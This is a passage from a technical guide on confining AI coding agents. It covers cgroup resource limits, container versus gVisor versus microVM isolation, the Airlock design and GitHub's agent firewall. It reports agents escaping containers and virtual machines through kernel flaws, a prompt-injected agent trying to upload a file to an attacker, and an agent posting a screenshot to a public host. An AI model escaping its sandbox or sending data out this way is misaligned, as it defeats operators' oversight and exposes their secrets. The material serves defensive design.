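chroot changes only a process's view of the file system, so the process can still use the network, send signals to other processes and make any system call. Container runtimes normally use a mount namespace and call pivot_root instead, which replaces the namespace's root file system and lets the runtime detach the old one. GitHub's chroot mode, which lets agents use programs installed on the runner, keeps the agent inside its container and relies on that container for isolation.

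### Files that are meant to cross the boundary

No runtime can completely prevent a coding agent from affecting programs outside its sandbox, because the agent has to produce files that those programs will use. The kernel checks who opens a file and how, but not whether its contents are safe. In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found that agents in four coding tools could cause effects outside their sandboxes by writing files that trusted programs on the host later acted on.

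NVIDIA recommends blocking writes outside the agent's working directory, partly because computers run some files automatically, such as the one that sets up a user's command line. This is worth doing, but the agent can still write to the working directory, which also contains instructions for other programs, such as build scripts and editor settings. Whoever builds the system therefore needs a list of every program outside the container that reads this directory. If a program only copies or displays the files, the risk is fairly small. A program that runs anything it finds there should run in the same confinement as the agent. Settings that the agent has no reason to change can be mounted read-only.

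A *Unix socket* appears in the file tree, but opening it connects a program to another running program. Mounting a socket in the agent's container therefore gives the agent access to everything the other program offers through it. Landlock could not restrict access to these sockets by file name until version 9 of its interface.

### Setting limits with control groups

None of these mechanisms stops a process from using all the memory that it can legitimately request. *Control groups* do this. A control group is a set of processes for which the kernel measures and limits the use of resources. In version 2, the groups form a tree, and an administrator sets limits by writing values to files. Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, documents the files that matter most here:

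| File | Value | Default | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| memory.max | Most memory the group may use, in bytes | No limit | The kernel frees what it can, then kills a process in the group |
| memory.min | Amount of memory the kernel will not take back from the group | 0 | Memory above this amount loses the protection |
| cpu.max | Microseconds of processor time per period, then the length of the period | No limit, with a period of 100,000 | The group waits for the next period |
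| pids.max | Number of processes and threads | No limit | Attempts to start another fail with an error |
| io.max | Bytes and operations per second, for reads and writes on each disk | No limit | The kernel delays further reads or writes |

If a builder forgets to set one of these files, that file imposes no limit. A parent group's limits apply to all the groups inside it, whatever their own limits are. The agent must be unable to write to the files that contain its own limits.

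Sandlock avoids control groups so that it can run without special privileges. Instead, its supervisor counts requests for memory and new processes. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for faulty programs, but they recommend control groups where a program may deliberately try to exhaust the kernel's memory.

### A machine with 4 processors and 16 GiB

On a machine that runs an agent, a firewall container, a gateway and three tool servers, the agent needs the most resources. Measurements in *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) help to size its share. They cover Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working on 144 software tasks with two different models. The agent program itself used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. The commands it ran, especially tests, raised the total to about 4 GB in the heaviest task. These bursts lasted one or two seconds, and memory use could change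 by almost 3 GB within one second. Processor use averaged below 14 per cent of one processor, with peaks above 175 per cent.

The following settings allow for those peaks. The disk figures assume a disk that can handle at least 250 MiB per second.

| Container | memory.max | memory.min | cpu.max | pids.max | io.max, reads and writes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 8 GiB | 0 | 200000 100000 | 1,024 | 100 MiB/s |
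| Firewall | 1 GiB | 256 MiB | 50000 100000 | 256 | 20 MiB/s |
| Gateway | 1 GiB | 256 MiB | 50000 100000 | 256 | 20 MiB/s |
| Each tool server | 1 GiB | 128 MiB | 25000 100000 | 128 | 20 MiB/s |
| Total | 13 GiB | 896 MiB | 3.75 processors | 1,920 | 200 MiB/s |

The totals leave 3 GiB of memory and a quarter of a processor for the kernel, Docker and the program that manages the job. In the actual file, the agent's disk limit would read `8:0 rbps=104857600 wbps=104857600`, where 8:0 identifies the disk. The helpers' figures are starting points for a team to replace after measuring its own firewall, gateway and tool servers.

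**Memory.** Suppose a faulty test keeps requesting memory. When the agent's group reaches its 8 GiB limit, the kernel first tries to free some, for example by discarding copies of files that it can read again from the disk. If that isn't enough, it kills a process in the agent's group. The firewall and gateway keep running. Without the limit, the test could fill all 16 GiB of the machine's memory, and the kernel would then choose a process to kill from all those on the machine, possibly the firewall.

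The kernel may still kill the agent program instead of the test, and the run then loses everything the model has worked out so far. To prevent this, the runtime can create two groups inside the agent's group, one for the agent program and one for its commands, and limit the commands to 7 GiB. A runaway test then reaches that limit first, and the agent program still has 1 GiB, more than five times what it usually needs. Setting memory.oom.group on the commands' group makes the kernel kill all the commands together, so that half of a test run isn't left running.

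Zheng and colleagues object to fixed limits like these. A limit high enough for the peaks wastes over 90 per cent of the memory most of the time, and a lower one kills the agent's work. On a server with 128 GB, reserving 2 to 4 GB for each agent leaves room for only 32 to 64 agents. Zheng and colleagues instead propose separate limits for each tool call, which the kernel adjusts as the call runs. Their objection is much weaker for a machine with one agent, where nothing else needs the spare memory.

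If programs outside the six containers use more than the remaining 3 GiB, the memory.min settings make the kernel take memory from the agent before it touches the helpers' protected share. A common mistake is to put the helpers' groups inside a parent whose own memory.min is 0, which reduces their protection to 0. The parent needs at least 896 MiB. Although memory.min keeps the kernel from taking back a helper's protected memory, the kernel can still kill the helper when the machine has nothing else to free. A separate setting, oom_score_adj, makes the kernel less likely to kill the firewall or gateway.

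**Processor time.** The agent may use 200,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000-microsecond period, the equivalent of two processors. If it starts four busy threads, they can occupy all four processors for 50 milliseconds, then must wait, without crashing, for the other 50. The helpers compete with the agent during the first half of each period, so a reply from the gateway may arrive some milliseconds late. An endless loop would continue at this rate until something else stopped it, so the job also needs a time limit.

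The processor limit may not cover processes with real-time priority, which run ahead of ordinary ones. A process normally needs a capability or an explicit allowance to get that priority, which is another reason to remove the agent's capabilities.

**Processes.** If a program keeps starting copies of itself, each new attempt fails once there are 1,024 processes and threads. A memory limit alone might not stop it, because that many copies may use little memory. At the process limit, the agent may be unable to start even the command that would end the copies. A trusted program outside the container can end every process in the group at once, including copies that are just starting, by writing to the file cgroup.kill.

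**Disk traffic.** If the agent writes continuously, the kernel slows it to 100 MiB per second, and the helpers can still read and write. Programs usually write to memory first, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. The kernel needs support from the file system to charge these delayed writes to the right group. According to Heo, ext4, XFS, Btrfs and two others provide it. On other file systems, the kernel charges the delayed writes to the top of the tree, where the agent's limit does not apply.

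The io.max setting limits how fast the agent can write to disk, but not how much space it can fill. At 100 MiB per second, the agent could fill 20 GiB of free disk in under three and a half minutes. A firewall that keeps its log on the same disk could then no longer record what the agent does. The agent therefore needs a storage quota or its own disk volume.

The agent can also use up a helper's allowance by giving the helper work. Thousands of open connections use memory in the firewall's group, and huge tool calls use memory in the gateway's. None of this memory counts toward the agent's own limits, so the firewall and gateway have to restrict the number and size of the requests they accept.

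### Weaker guarantees for availability and timing

Page tables and file permissions protect confidentiality and integrity by controlling what a program can read or change. Each check either allows or denies access, and when the kernel and hardware work correctly, an attacker gains nothing by repeating a denied request.

Resource limits are less exact. Heo describes memory accounting as "not completely water-tight", though good enough to control use to a reasonable extent. A group can briefly exceed its memory limit. When two groups use the same memory, such as a file that both have open, the kernel counts it against one of them, and which one is not certain in advance. The containers also share parts of the kernel that have no limit of their own.

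GitHub lists processor and resource isolation beside memory isolation, but a reviewer should not treat them as equally strong. The difference matters little on GitHub's hosted runners, because an agent that freezes its virtual machine mostly delays its own job. But on a server that runs agents for many customers, one agent could slow or stop the others' work.

When a component stops working, the loss of availability can also become a loss of security. If the firewall crashes and the agent has no other route to the network, the agent only loses its connection, but if a monitoring program crashes and the agent carries on, the agent runs unmonitored. A builder can test each helper by killing it during a run and checking what the agent can do afterwards.

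Timing has the weakest protection. The cpu.max setting limits a program's processor time, but it does not close side channels such as the traces a program leaves in the processor's caches. Another control-group setting, cpuset.cpus, can confine the agent to some processors and the helpers to others. This reduces the interference, but processors on the same chip often share a cache. It also reduces capacity: on a machine with four processors, reserving one for the helpers leaves everything else with three quarters of the capacity.

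## Choosing between a shared kernel, a user-space kernel and a virtual machine

Namespaces, system-call filters and control groups are features of the same kernel, so one flaw in it can defeat them all. A builder can accept this risk and try to reduce it, or put more software between the agent and the kernel. gVisor is a *user-space kernel*, a program that answers a container's system calls so that few reach the real kernel. A *microVM*, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has few emulated devices, gives the agent its own kernel. The agent can also have a whole machine to itself.

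### Following one file read through each design

To escape, an attacker who has taken over the agent needs a flaw in the code that handles the agent's requests. The design determines which code handles even a simple request, such as reading a file.

When a command in a container reads a file, it makes a system call, and the host's kernel finds the file and copies out its contents. Unless a filter blocks some of Linux's hundreds of system calls, an attacker can use any of them against that kernel, as Wiederhake points out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Container* (2026).

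In gVisor, a program called the Sentry intercepts the contained program's system calls. The Sentry reimplements much of Linux in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the main language of the Linux kernel. It handles a call using its own state where it can. When it needs something from the host, it makes its own system calls, which a seccomp filter restricts. To reach the host, an attacker usually has to take over the Sentry and then find a second flaw in the few host functions the Sentry can use.

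In a microVM, the command calls the *guest kernel*, the one inside the virtual machine. The guest's page tables lead to addresses that only appear to be physical, and the processor translates them again using tables that the hypervisor controls. On Linux, the hypervisor usually has two parts. KVM, part of the host's kernel, runs the guest's processors and manages its memory. A *virtual machine monitor*, an ordinary program on the host, emulates the disk, the network card and other devices. To read from the disk, a driver in the guest writes a request into shared memory and signals the monitor, which reads the data and puts it in the shared memory. An attacker can become root in the guest and rewrite its kernel, but still has to get past KVM or the monitor to reach the host.

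| Option | Code that handles the agent's requests | What else the boundary depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hardened container | Every part of the host's kernel that the filter leaves open | Container runtime, correct settings |
| gVisor | The Sentry | Host functions that the Sentry uses, its filter, container runtime |
| MicroVM | Guest kernel, then KVM and the monitor's devices | The rest of the host's kernel, the processor's virtualisation features |
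| Separate machine | Its own kernel, then services on other machines | Network equipment, the system that starts and erases the machine |

### The case for a hardened container

Containers start quickly. Wang and Zheng measured 300 milliseconds for Docker, and the open-source project getkern reports about 3.5 milliseconds for its containers. Containers also need no memory for a second kernel, and they run most Linux programs unchanged. Docker is an exception, because running it inside a container normally requires privileges that weaken the container's isolation.

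A container that shares the host's kernel relies on a lot of code being correct, including both the kernel and the software that assembles the container. Voss (2026), in *The Jail Is a Rather Better Container*, counts 258,735 lines in Docker's assembly software, compared with 9,877 in the equivalent on FreeBSD, another operating system. Most of that software runs before the agent starts, so the agent has little chance to attack it. The kernel is a greater concern because it handles the agent's requests throughout the run.

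Wiederhake lists several Linux kernel flaws that came to light in 2026. GhostLock had been in the kernel since 2011, and a public exploit gives any local user root access in five seconds. Another flaw is in the IPv6 code. He reports confirmed container escapes for both, and according to SecurityWeek, agents inside OpenAI used the IPv6 flaw to escape a container in July 2026, when the flaw was already public. A third, Copy Fail, dates from 2017 and has an exploit that works every time.

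Hardening makes a real difference to some of these. An attacker needs to create a network namespace to use the IPv6 flaw, and a runtime can forbid that. For Copy Fail, the security company Bugcrowd ranked urgency by type of isolation:

- Shared build machines and sandboxes for AI-written code were at the highest risk, and Bugcrowd advised moving them to microVMs or gVisor.
- Containers whose filter already blocked the affected kernel interface could wait for the normal patching schedule.
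- Machines dedicated to one customer needed a patch at standard priority, because an attacker would gain only that customer's machine.
- gVisor and Firecracker, a widely used microVM monitor, were unaffected.

Bugcrowd justifies the last item by saying there is no shared host kernel, which is imprecise for gVisor. gVisor runs on the host's kernel, but the Sentry sits between that kernel and the container.

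A hardened container is easiest to justify inside a virtual machine that runs one job and is then deleted, as on GitHub's standard runners. A kernel flaw there could expose the job's model key and tool tokens, but the write token and other customers' jobs are outside that machine. If the tokens expire quickly and grant little access, a team may reasonably accept that risk in exchange for speed and simplicity. The same container is much harder to justify on a long-lived server that many customers share.

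### What 948 kernel flaws mean for a container

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search for flaws in the Linux kernel. *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (Leong, 2026) summarises the stages. Scout agents chose parts of the code to examine, and analyst agents searched them for suspicious logic. Triage agents then reproduced 1,724 flaws in isolated virtual machines. Exploit agents gained root access through 948 of them despite standard defences such as KASLR, which puts the kernel at an unpredictable place in memory. The system also drafted patches for people to review. The run cost $1.2 million in model usage, or roughly $1,280 per flaw according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026).

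All 948 are *local privilege escalations*, which let someone with an ordinary account become root. A process in a hardened container has less access than an ordinary account, so 948 is not a count of container escapes. The container's filter may block the system call needed to reach a flaw. Some flaws may require capabilities that a process can get only by creating a user namespace, and others may be in drivers that a given machine never loads. Even if an exploit succeeds, a process that gains only root's user ID may still be subject to the container's other restrictions. An attacker who can change the kernel's memory can remove those restrictions.

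Even so, a count this high makes it risky to rely on a container alone. If hardening blocked 99 per cent of these flaws, about nine would remain, and an attacker needs only one. The 99 per cent figure is illustrative, and the real share depends on each team's filter and kernel configuration. The total could also be higher than 948, because that count came from one run of one system, and OpenAI reports that stronger models find more.

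OpenAI says kernel maintainers are patching quickly, but a patch protects only the machines that install it. A team can learn more about its own exposure by sampling the published fixes and checking whether its container could have reached the code they changed. This would also show which system calls are worth blocking.

### gVisor for agents that use ordinary containers

gVisor's best case is a team that already uses containers and wants far less of the host's kernel within the agent's reach. It installs as a Docker runtime, so an existing container can often use it after a change to one option. It can also run without the processor's virtualisation features, which helps inside cloud machines that do not offer them.

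*Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) shows how much software now works in gVisor. Perot and Chen ran three agents, OpenClaw, PicoClaw and Hermes Agent, in separate gVisor sandboxes on one cloud machine with eight GPUs. The chat server the agents used to talk to each other and the server that ran their language models also had their own sandboxes. Perot and Chen admit that the combination makes no practical sense, but each part is something a real agent might need.

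The Hermes Agent setup is the most useful to copy. Hermes runs its commands in containers managed by a separate copy of Docker inside a gVisor sandbox. Hermes runs in another sandbox and controls that Docker through a Unix socket the two sandboxes share. This gives the agent control of only the Docker sandbox, whereas access to the host's Docker would give it control of the host. The inner Docker has every Linux capability, but these apply only within the Sentry, gVisor's user-space kernel, and not to the host. Perot and Chen used the same method to build a browser they did not trust, then copied out the finished container image and ran it in another sandbox.

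Docker Compose, which starts groups of containers, could not look up container names with gVisor's separate network stacks, so Perot and Chen gave the containers fixed addresses. Docker inside gVisor also needs extra permission to send raw network traffic and to share sockets with the host. The demonstration's first set-up command enables these permissions for every sandbox, but a production system should grant them only to the sandbox that runs Docker. Access to a graphics processor also weakens the sandbox's isolation, because gVisor passes many requests for the processor to the host's driver.

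During the demonstration, OpenClaw took a screenshot of a website but could not display it in its chat window. It uploaded the image to a public hosting service and replied with the link. gVisor did not block the upload, because the agent was using a network connection it was allowed to have.

gVisor's cost in speed varies with the work. A program that calculates for a minute makes few system calls and loses little. Installing packages, searching a repository and compiling many small files all make a great many calls, and the Sentry adds work to each one. Measurements by Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, help to put this in proportion. They ran OpenClaw on 12 tasks in a container inside a single virtual machine. An average task took 85.7 seconds, of which local work accounted for 15.5, and most of the rest was time spent waiting for the language model. Even if gVisor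 doubled the local time, such a task would take only 18 per cent longer. A team with a ten-minute test suite would notice the delay much more and should time that suite before deciding.

### MicroVMs and where to draw the line around them

Amazon designed Firecracker to run many customers' short programs on shared cloud servers. It boots in 125 milliseconds with under 5 MB of overhead. Docker quotes these figures but warns that they don't apply to its own product. The boot is faster than the 300 milliseconds measured for a Docker container, although the tests used different machines and stopped timing at different points. A 125-millisecond boot matters little in a task that lasts 85 seconds, but the time adds up if a runtime starts a new sandbox for every command. At 30 commands a minute, Firecracker would spend nearly 4 seconds of each minute booting, while Sandlock, a shared-kernel sandbox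 by Wang and Zheng, would spend less than a fifth of a second.

The memory figure covers only Firecracker itself. The guest's kernel, programs and cached files need additional memory, and the builder still has to allow for bursts in the agent's memory use. A guest can also retain memory after a burst, so microVMs use a shared server's memory less efficiently than containers do.

Firecracker has a second barrier in case an attacker takes over the monitor. *Firecracker, io_uring and validating layers of defense* (antiTree, 2026) describes how a program called the *jailer* sets it up. The jailer starts as root and prepares a restricted directory tree, namespaces, control groups, an unprivileged user ID and resource limits. It then gives up its privileges and becomes the monitor. An attacker who broke out through a flaw in the monitor would still be inside something like a hardened container.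 The jailer needs as much scrutiny as the barrier it builds. In a since-fixed flaw that antiTree describes, which affected only Arm machines, the jailer changed files while still root without first confirming that they were the intended ones.

*Kata Containers* is an open-source project that lets container tools start virtual machines. It works with several virtual machine monitors, including Firecracker, so its speed and memory use depend on the monitor and the guest's software. It best suits Kubernetes clusters whose operators want a separate kernel for each agent without changing how they deploy containers. Kubernetes groups related containers into *pods*, and Kata gives each pod one virtual machine. If the agent, the firewall container and the gateway are in the same pod, they still share a kernel, and a flaw in it would expose the helpers' keys just as it would with ordinary containers.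 The extra kernel protects the helpers from the agent only if they are in a different pod.

### Docker's private daemon for each agent

Coding agents often need to build and run containers, which they do through the *Docker daemon*, a background program that normally runs as root. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that an agent allowed to use the host's daemon can start a container with access to any of the host's files. Running a second daemon in the agent's container avoids this but weakens that container's isolation.

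Docker Sandboxes, a Docker product, runs each agent session in its own microVM with a private daemon. The agent can become root, install packages and start any container, all on the guest's kernel. The host controls which files, network destinations and secrets the agent can use, and the credentials stay outside the virtual machine.

Docker rejected general-purpose virtual machines because they start too slowly. WebAssembly and similar language sandboxes start quickly but cannot run arbitrary shell commands or install system packages. Firecracker runs only on Linux, and many developers use macOS or Windows. Docker therefore wrote a new virtual machine monitor that uses each system's built-in virtualisation.

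These are good reasons for choosing a microVM, but Docker overstates them when it says that an agent trying to escape "hits a wall" and that there is no trade-off. The new monitor is code that the agent can attack, and it has been in use for far less time than Firecracker. The agent can also still affect the host through any project directory they share. Docker describes start-up as near-instant but doesn't give a figure.

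According to Docker's *Architecture*, a sandbox's virtual machine keeps its packages, images and files until someone removes the sandbox. This saves time when an agent resumes a task, but it also preserves an attacker's changes across restarts. Teams that accept tasks from strangers should remove the sandbox after each task.

### Why many developers run no sandbox

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) surveyed 68 users of coding agents, of whom 26 used a sandbox, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one. Among those 35, 60 per cent had never considered it and about a quarter thought the security benefit was not worth the effort.

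Prasakis recruited respondents informally through his professional network, a start-up community and university forums, and does not treat the results as representative. A third of them worked in security, so use among developers in general may well be lower.

Docker argues that developers skip a sandbox if it is slow. The complaints from the 33 current and former users suggest that inconvenience matters more. Eight had trouble with ports and networking, eight had to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found file sharing hard or slow. If this pattern holds more widely, cutting another 100 milliseconds from the boot time would persuade few people to use a sandbox. A sandbox that employers switch on by default would reach developers who have never thought about using one.

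Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Claude Code on macOS, to address these complaints. It automatically shares the developer's current directory, forwards network ports and reuses an existing login, while a proxy on the host keeps the agent's credentials out of the virtual machine. He then tested whether SideKernel and four similar products had built-in support for 23 tasks. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each supported 19, and Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM each supported 12. The tests check only whether a feature exists, not how easy it is to use or how secure it is, and Prasakis developed both the tests and SideKernel.

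Some of the convenience weakens security, as he acknowledges. The agent can change or destroy anything in the shared directory, and a malicious one could open ports on the developer's machine. Unlike Docker Sandboxes, SideKernel has no custom list of permitted domains and no log of the destinations an agent contacts. Its save command also carries installed packages and settings into later sandboxes, so saving after a compromised session could infect the next one. Even so, SideKernel is much safer than the likely alternative of running the agent directly on a laptop.

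### How far to trust a virtual machine

After the security firm Trail of Bits tested an AI agent against an ordinary virtual machine, Dinaburg concluded in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) that people should no longer assume such a machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

Defenders of microVMs can reply that an ordinary virtual machine exposes more than an agent needs. General-purpose virtual machine monitors emulate many hardware devices, and each one adds code that the guest can attack. Firecracker omits most of those devices, so flaws in them do not affect it. Patching quickly also helps, since two of the three escapes in the Trail of Bits test used flaws that were already public. Patching needs to include fixes that a Linux distribution has been slow to adopt, because one escape worked on a system with all its standard updates.

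Neither measure closes the gap completely. The remaining escape used previously unknown flaws. A small set of devices also does not protect KVM or the rest of the host's kernel. Yibelo's *Firecracker VM Escape* reports an escape from Firecracker through the host's kernel that ended with root access to the host. The jailer cannot contain such an attack because it relies on the same kernel.

A microVM is still a considerable improvement on a container, because it removes most of the host's system calls from the agent's direct reach, and with them many of the flaws that OpenAI was searching for. But a runtime for highly capable agents should be designed so that an agent that escapes finds little of value on the host.

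### Airlock's second protected machine

Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the agent will take over both its own virtual machine and the host. Their design, Airlock, uses *confidential virtual machines*, whose memory the processor and its firmware protect even from the hypervisor. Cloud customers normally use them to keep data from the cloud provider. Putting the agent in one does little to contain it, because the protection is meant to keep the host out of the guest. Putting the agent and its guard in the same one would leave the guard exposed to the agent.

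Airlock therefore uses two. The agent and its tools run in a *workload* machine, and a separate Airlock machine holds the policies, the credentials and the software that enforces them. The workload machine has only two devices for outside communication, one for network connections and one for files, and the Airlock machine operates both. Firmware stops the workload machine from sharing memory with the host or any other machine. A new connection goes through these steps:

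1. The agent tries to connect to a website. A small program beside it, called the broker, intercepts the request and sends it to the Airlock machine.
2. A supervisor there checks the destination and the type of request against the user's policy.
3. If the policy allows the request, the supervisor replaces the agent's fake credential with the real one.
4. The supervisor opens the connection through the Airlock machine's own network card and relays the data.

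An attacker who controls the workload machine's kernel can bypass the broker and forge requests, but the supervisor checks those requests like any others. Similarly, the Airlock machine serves the workload machine's entire file system, so the file-access rules apply to every process there, including those running as root.

An optional ledger records file operations and connections in an append-only service outside the device. Each new encrypted web connection waits until the service has stored its record. If an attacker later takes over the Airlock machine, the earlier records remain, except for a few seconds of activity other than these connections.

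The design still requires trusting the processor, the firmware (to which the researchers added 629 lines) and everything in the Airlock machine, including a full Linux kernel. The agent can reach that kernel only through two narrow devices, which expose far less to attack than the system calls open to a container. Abdollahi and colleagues exclude physical attacks, denial of service and the misuse of permitted services, and they say some covert channels remain. If an escaped agent found a network route through the host, the Airlock machine could not filter its traffic but would still keep the user's credentials out of reach.

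The researchers built Airlock on NVIDIA's agent runtime, OpenShell, and compared it with OpenShell running in one virtual machine. They gave both the same total memory and number of processors, and ran each of the 12 OpenClaw tasks six times.

| Measurement | One virtual machine | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Average task, start to finish | 85.7 s | 91.4 s |
| Average task with the ledger on | Not applicable | 95.0 s |
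| Local work per task | 15.5 s | 20.7 s |
| Round trip for a 64-byte message | 35.3 µs | 30.9 µs |
| Round trip for a 256 KB message | 171.8 µs | 374.5 µs |
| Bulk transfer between agent and supervisor | Baseline | 51–70% slower |
| Delay for a small write forced to disk | Baseline | 2.5 times as long |

A typical task took only 7 per cent longer with Airlock, mostly because much of the time was spent waiting for the language model. That figure is rough because the agent did not take the same steps each time. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4 per cent faster, but the agent also took fewer steps. Local time per step rose by 28 per cent, which is a better guide for work that rarely calls a model. Most other file operations slowed by no more than 14 per cent.

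No commercial processor had the Arm features Airlock needs when the team did this work, so they ran the speed tests on a development board that imitates those features in software. The figures may improve on real hardware. The evaluation measures Airlock's performance, while the argument for its security is based on an analysis of its design. Supporting Intel and AMD processors would require further work and the manufacturers' cooperation.

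Builders can use the basic arrangement now, with ordinary virtual machines. If the agent is in one and the firewall, gateway and keys are in another, a flaw in the agent's kernel no longer exposes the helpers, though a hypervisor flaw still could. Using two physical machines removes the dependence on a shared hypervisor, so the agent would have to attack the helpers over the network. This is the strongest argument for a separate machine, but the setup needs extra hardware and time to erase the agent's machine between jobs.

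### Matching the boundary to the job

Code counts as untrusted if the agent downloads it or writes it after reading a stranger's text. Such code can be dangerous even when the model has little hacking skill, because a malicious package can contain a finished exploit. The agent's own skill matters more as it learns to adapt public exploits or find new flaws. An operator who does not know how capable an agent is should assume the higher level. The damage an escape could do depends on what else shares the machine, including helpers that hold keys, a developer's personal files and other customers.

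The table gives the weakest option that seems reasonable in each case. If several rows apply, the lowest of them should decide.

| Who wrote the code | What the agent can do | Who or what shares the machine | Minimum boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own team | Ordinary coding | Nothing valuable | Hardened container |
| Strangers | Ordinary coding | One job's helpers, with short-lived keys | Hardened container in a virtual machine used for one job, or gVisor if the tests run fast enough |
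| Strangers | Ordinary coding, including building containers | A developer's files and accounts | MicroVM with a private Docker daemon and credentials outside it |
| Anyone | Adapting public exploits | One job's helpers, with valuable keys | MicroVM for the agent, helpers in another virtual machine, prompt patching |
| Anyone | Adapting public exploits | Other customers | One microVM per customer, few devices, a jailed monitor, prompt patching |
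| Anyone | Finding new kernel or hypervisor flaws | Anything valuable | Separate machine for the agent, with the firewall and keys on another |

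## Controlling network access with a firewall container

A separate kernel makes it harder for an agent to reach other programs on its machine, but it does not affect data the agent sends over a permitted connection. A runtime needs another mechanism to control which destinations the agent can contact. GitHub Agentic Workflows uses the Agent Workflow Firewall (AWF), an open-source program that runs a command and lets it contact only listed domains. AWF is on by default, and any repository on github.com can use it now that Agentic Workflows is out of public preview. GitHub announced that change on 28 October, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

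### From an empty network to a running agent

Programs send data over a network in *packets*. Each packet carries the numeric address of its destination and a *port*, a number that usually indicates the kind of service, such as 443 for encrypted websites (HTTPS) and 80 for unencrypted ones (HTTP). The Linux kernel can accept, drop or redirect packets according to rules that an administrator sets with iptables. These rules match addresses and ports, but the owner of a workflow wants to permit domain names such as pypi.org. AWF therefore uses the rules to redirect traffic to the Squid proxy, which checks the names.

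GitHub's *AGENTS.md*, a guide for coding agents that work on the firewall's own code, describes most of the current start-up sequence:

1. The awf program starts on the runner with root privileges and reads its configuration. Under GitHub's *AWF Configuration Specification*, an invalid configuration file must stop the run before any of the agent's command executes.
2. The program creates a private Docker network and reserves fixed addresses on it for Squid and the agent.
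3. It adds packet rules on the host, in a list that Docker consults before its own rules. For traffic from the private network, they accept anything that Squid sends, connections to Squid, and name lookups to approved servers. They drop everything else.
4. Docker starts Squid with the list of domains and waits until Squid passes a health check. The API proxy starts next if the workflow uses it.
5. The agent's container starts but does not run the agent yet. A helper named awf-iptables-init joins the container's network namespace and adds more packet rules there. These redirect ports 80 and 443 to Squid and block services such as SSH, email and databases. The helper then creates a file to signal that it has finished.
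6. When that file appears, the start-up program in the agent's container prepares the file tree, gives up its special capabilities and runs the agent as an ordinary user.

In GitHub's description from early 2026, the fifth step worked differently. The agent's container set its own redirection rules and then dropped CAP_NET_ADMIN, the capability needed to change them. By June 2026, only the short-lived helper received that capability. The newer design is safer because it doesn't rely on the agent's container to drop the capability correctly. GitHub's trust model still described the older design in May, so a reviewer should check the installed version.

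| Part | Powers | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| awf program on the runner | Root on the runner, control of Docker and of the host's packet rules | Whole run, including clean-up |
| Squid | Connections to any outside address, knowledge of every domain requested through it | Whole run |
| awf-iptables-init | CAP_NET_ADMIN in the agent's network namespace | Until it has set the rules |
| Start-up program in the agent's container | CAP_SYS_ADMIN and CAP_SYS_CHROOT | Until it starts the agent |
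| Agent and its commands | None of these capabilities; may contact Squid and approved name servers | Whole run |

GitHub's trust model treats the firewall as a single privileged container that configures the network and launches the agent. The table shows that these powers are spread over several programs. The awf program has the most power, but the agent cannot send it requests directly. Squid has less power but handles input from the agent throughout the run, so a compromised agent can reach a flaw in Squid more easily than one in awf.

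The container images also need protection, because a malicious Squid image could do everything Squid can. By default, AWF downloads the images labelled `latest`. GitHub's *Release v0.27.3* lists an option that pins each image to a hash of its contents, which teams should use.

### One allowed request and one refused

Suppose the workflow that investigates failing tests permits GitHub's `python` bundle, a ready-made list of package sites. The agent runs pip, Python's package installer, which needs to contact pypi.org:

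1. pip finds Squid's address in an environment variable and asks Squid to open a connection to pypi.org on port 443. This is a CONNECT request.
2. Squid compares the name with the blocked domains first and the permitted domains second. It finds pypi.org among the permitted ones.
3. Squid opens the connection from its own address, which the host's packet rules accept.
4. pip and the website set up encryption between themselves. Squid relays the data without being able to read it.
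5. Squid logs the domain with the code TCP_TUNNEL.

Suppose an injected instruction makes the agent upload a file to an attacker's website. The upload command sends Squid the same kind of request, but the attacker's domain is not on the list. Squid returns the error 403 Forbidden and logs the code TCP_DENIED. It never contacts the website, and the command never sends the file.

When a program ignores the proxy setting and tries to reach a website directly, the rules in the agent's namespace redirect its packets to Squid. If the connection is encrypted, Squid rejects it even when the domain is on the list, because the program starts to negotiate encryption without first sending a CONNECT request. Maven, a Java build tool, needs its own proxy settings for this reason. The firewall is transparent to the agent only for unencrypted requests, whose domain Squid can read, although GitHub's earlier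 documentation calls it transparent. This limitation does not weaken security, but it can confuse a developer whose permitted connection fails.

### When the firewall fails closed

A system *fails closed* if a fault blocks access and *fails open* if a fault permits it. GitHub describes its firewall as "Fail-secure, not fail-open" and lists what happens when each part breaks. If Squid crashes, the agent's connections time out. If the redirection rules are missing, packets sent straight to the internet reach the host's rules, which drop them. If name lookups stop working, the agent cannot connect by name.

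The one exception on GitHub's list is an attacker with root on the runner, who can delete the host's rules. GitHub accepts this because such an attacker could already read the job's secrets and alter its code, and because each job sets the rules again.

For crashes, the claim is well supported by the design. It does not cover a Squid that keeps running under an attacker's control, and it does not cover an owner who opens the firewall deliberately. GitHub's *Sandbox Configuration* and the firewall's list of options include several settings that do so:

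| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| `sandbox.agent: false` | Removes the firewall, so the agent can contact any site |
| `--enable-dind` | Gives the agent access to the host's Docker, through which it can bypass the firewall |
| `--enable-host-access` | Lets the agent contact services on the runner, on ports 80 and 443 unless the owner lists others |
| `--allow-host-service-ports 22` | Opens the runner's SSH port to the agent |

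In December 2025, AWF let the agent start containers by default. A script replaced the `docker` command and moved each new container onto the firewall's network. GitHub recognised that an agent might get around the script and relied on the host's rules to catch any container started that way. But the rules it published apply only to packets from the firewall's network, so they would not cover a container on a different network. AWF now hides Docker from the agent by default, and the option to expose it carries a warning that this allows the firewall to be bypassed.

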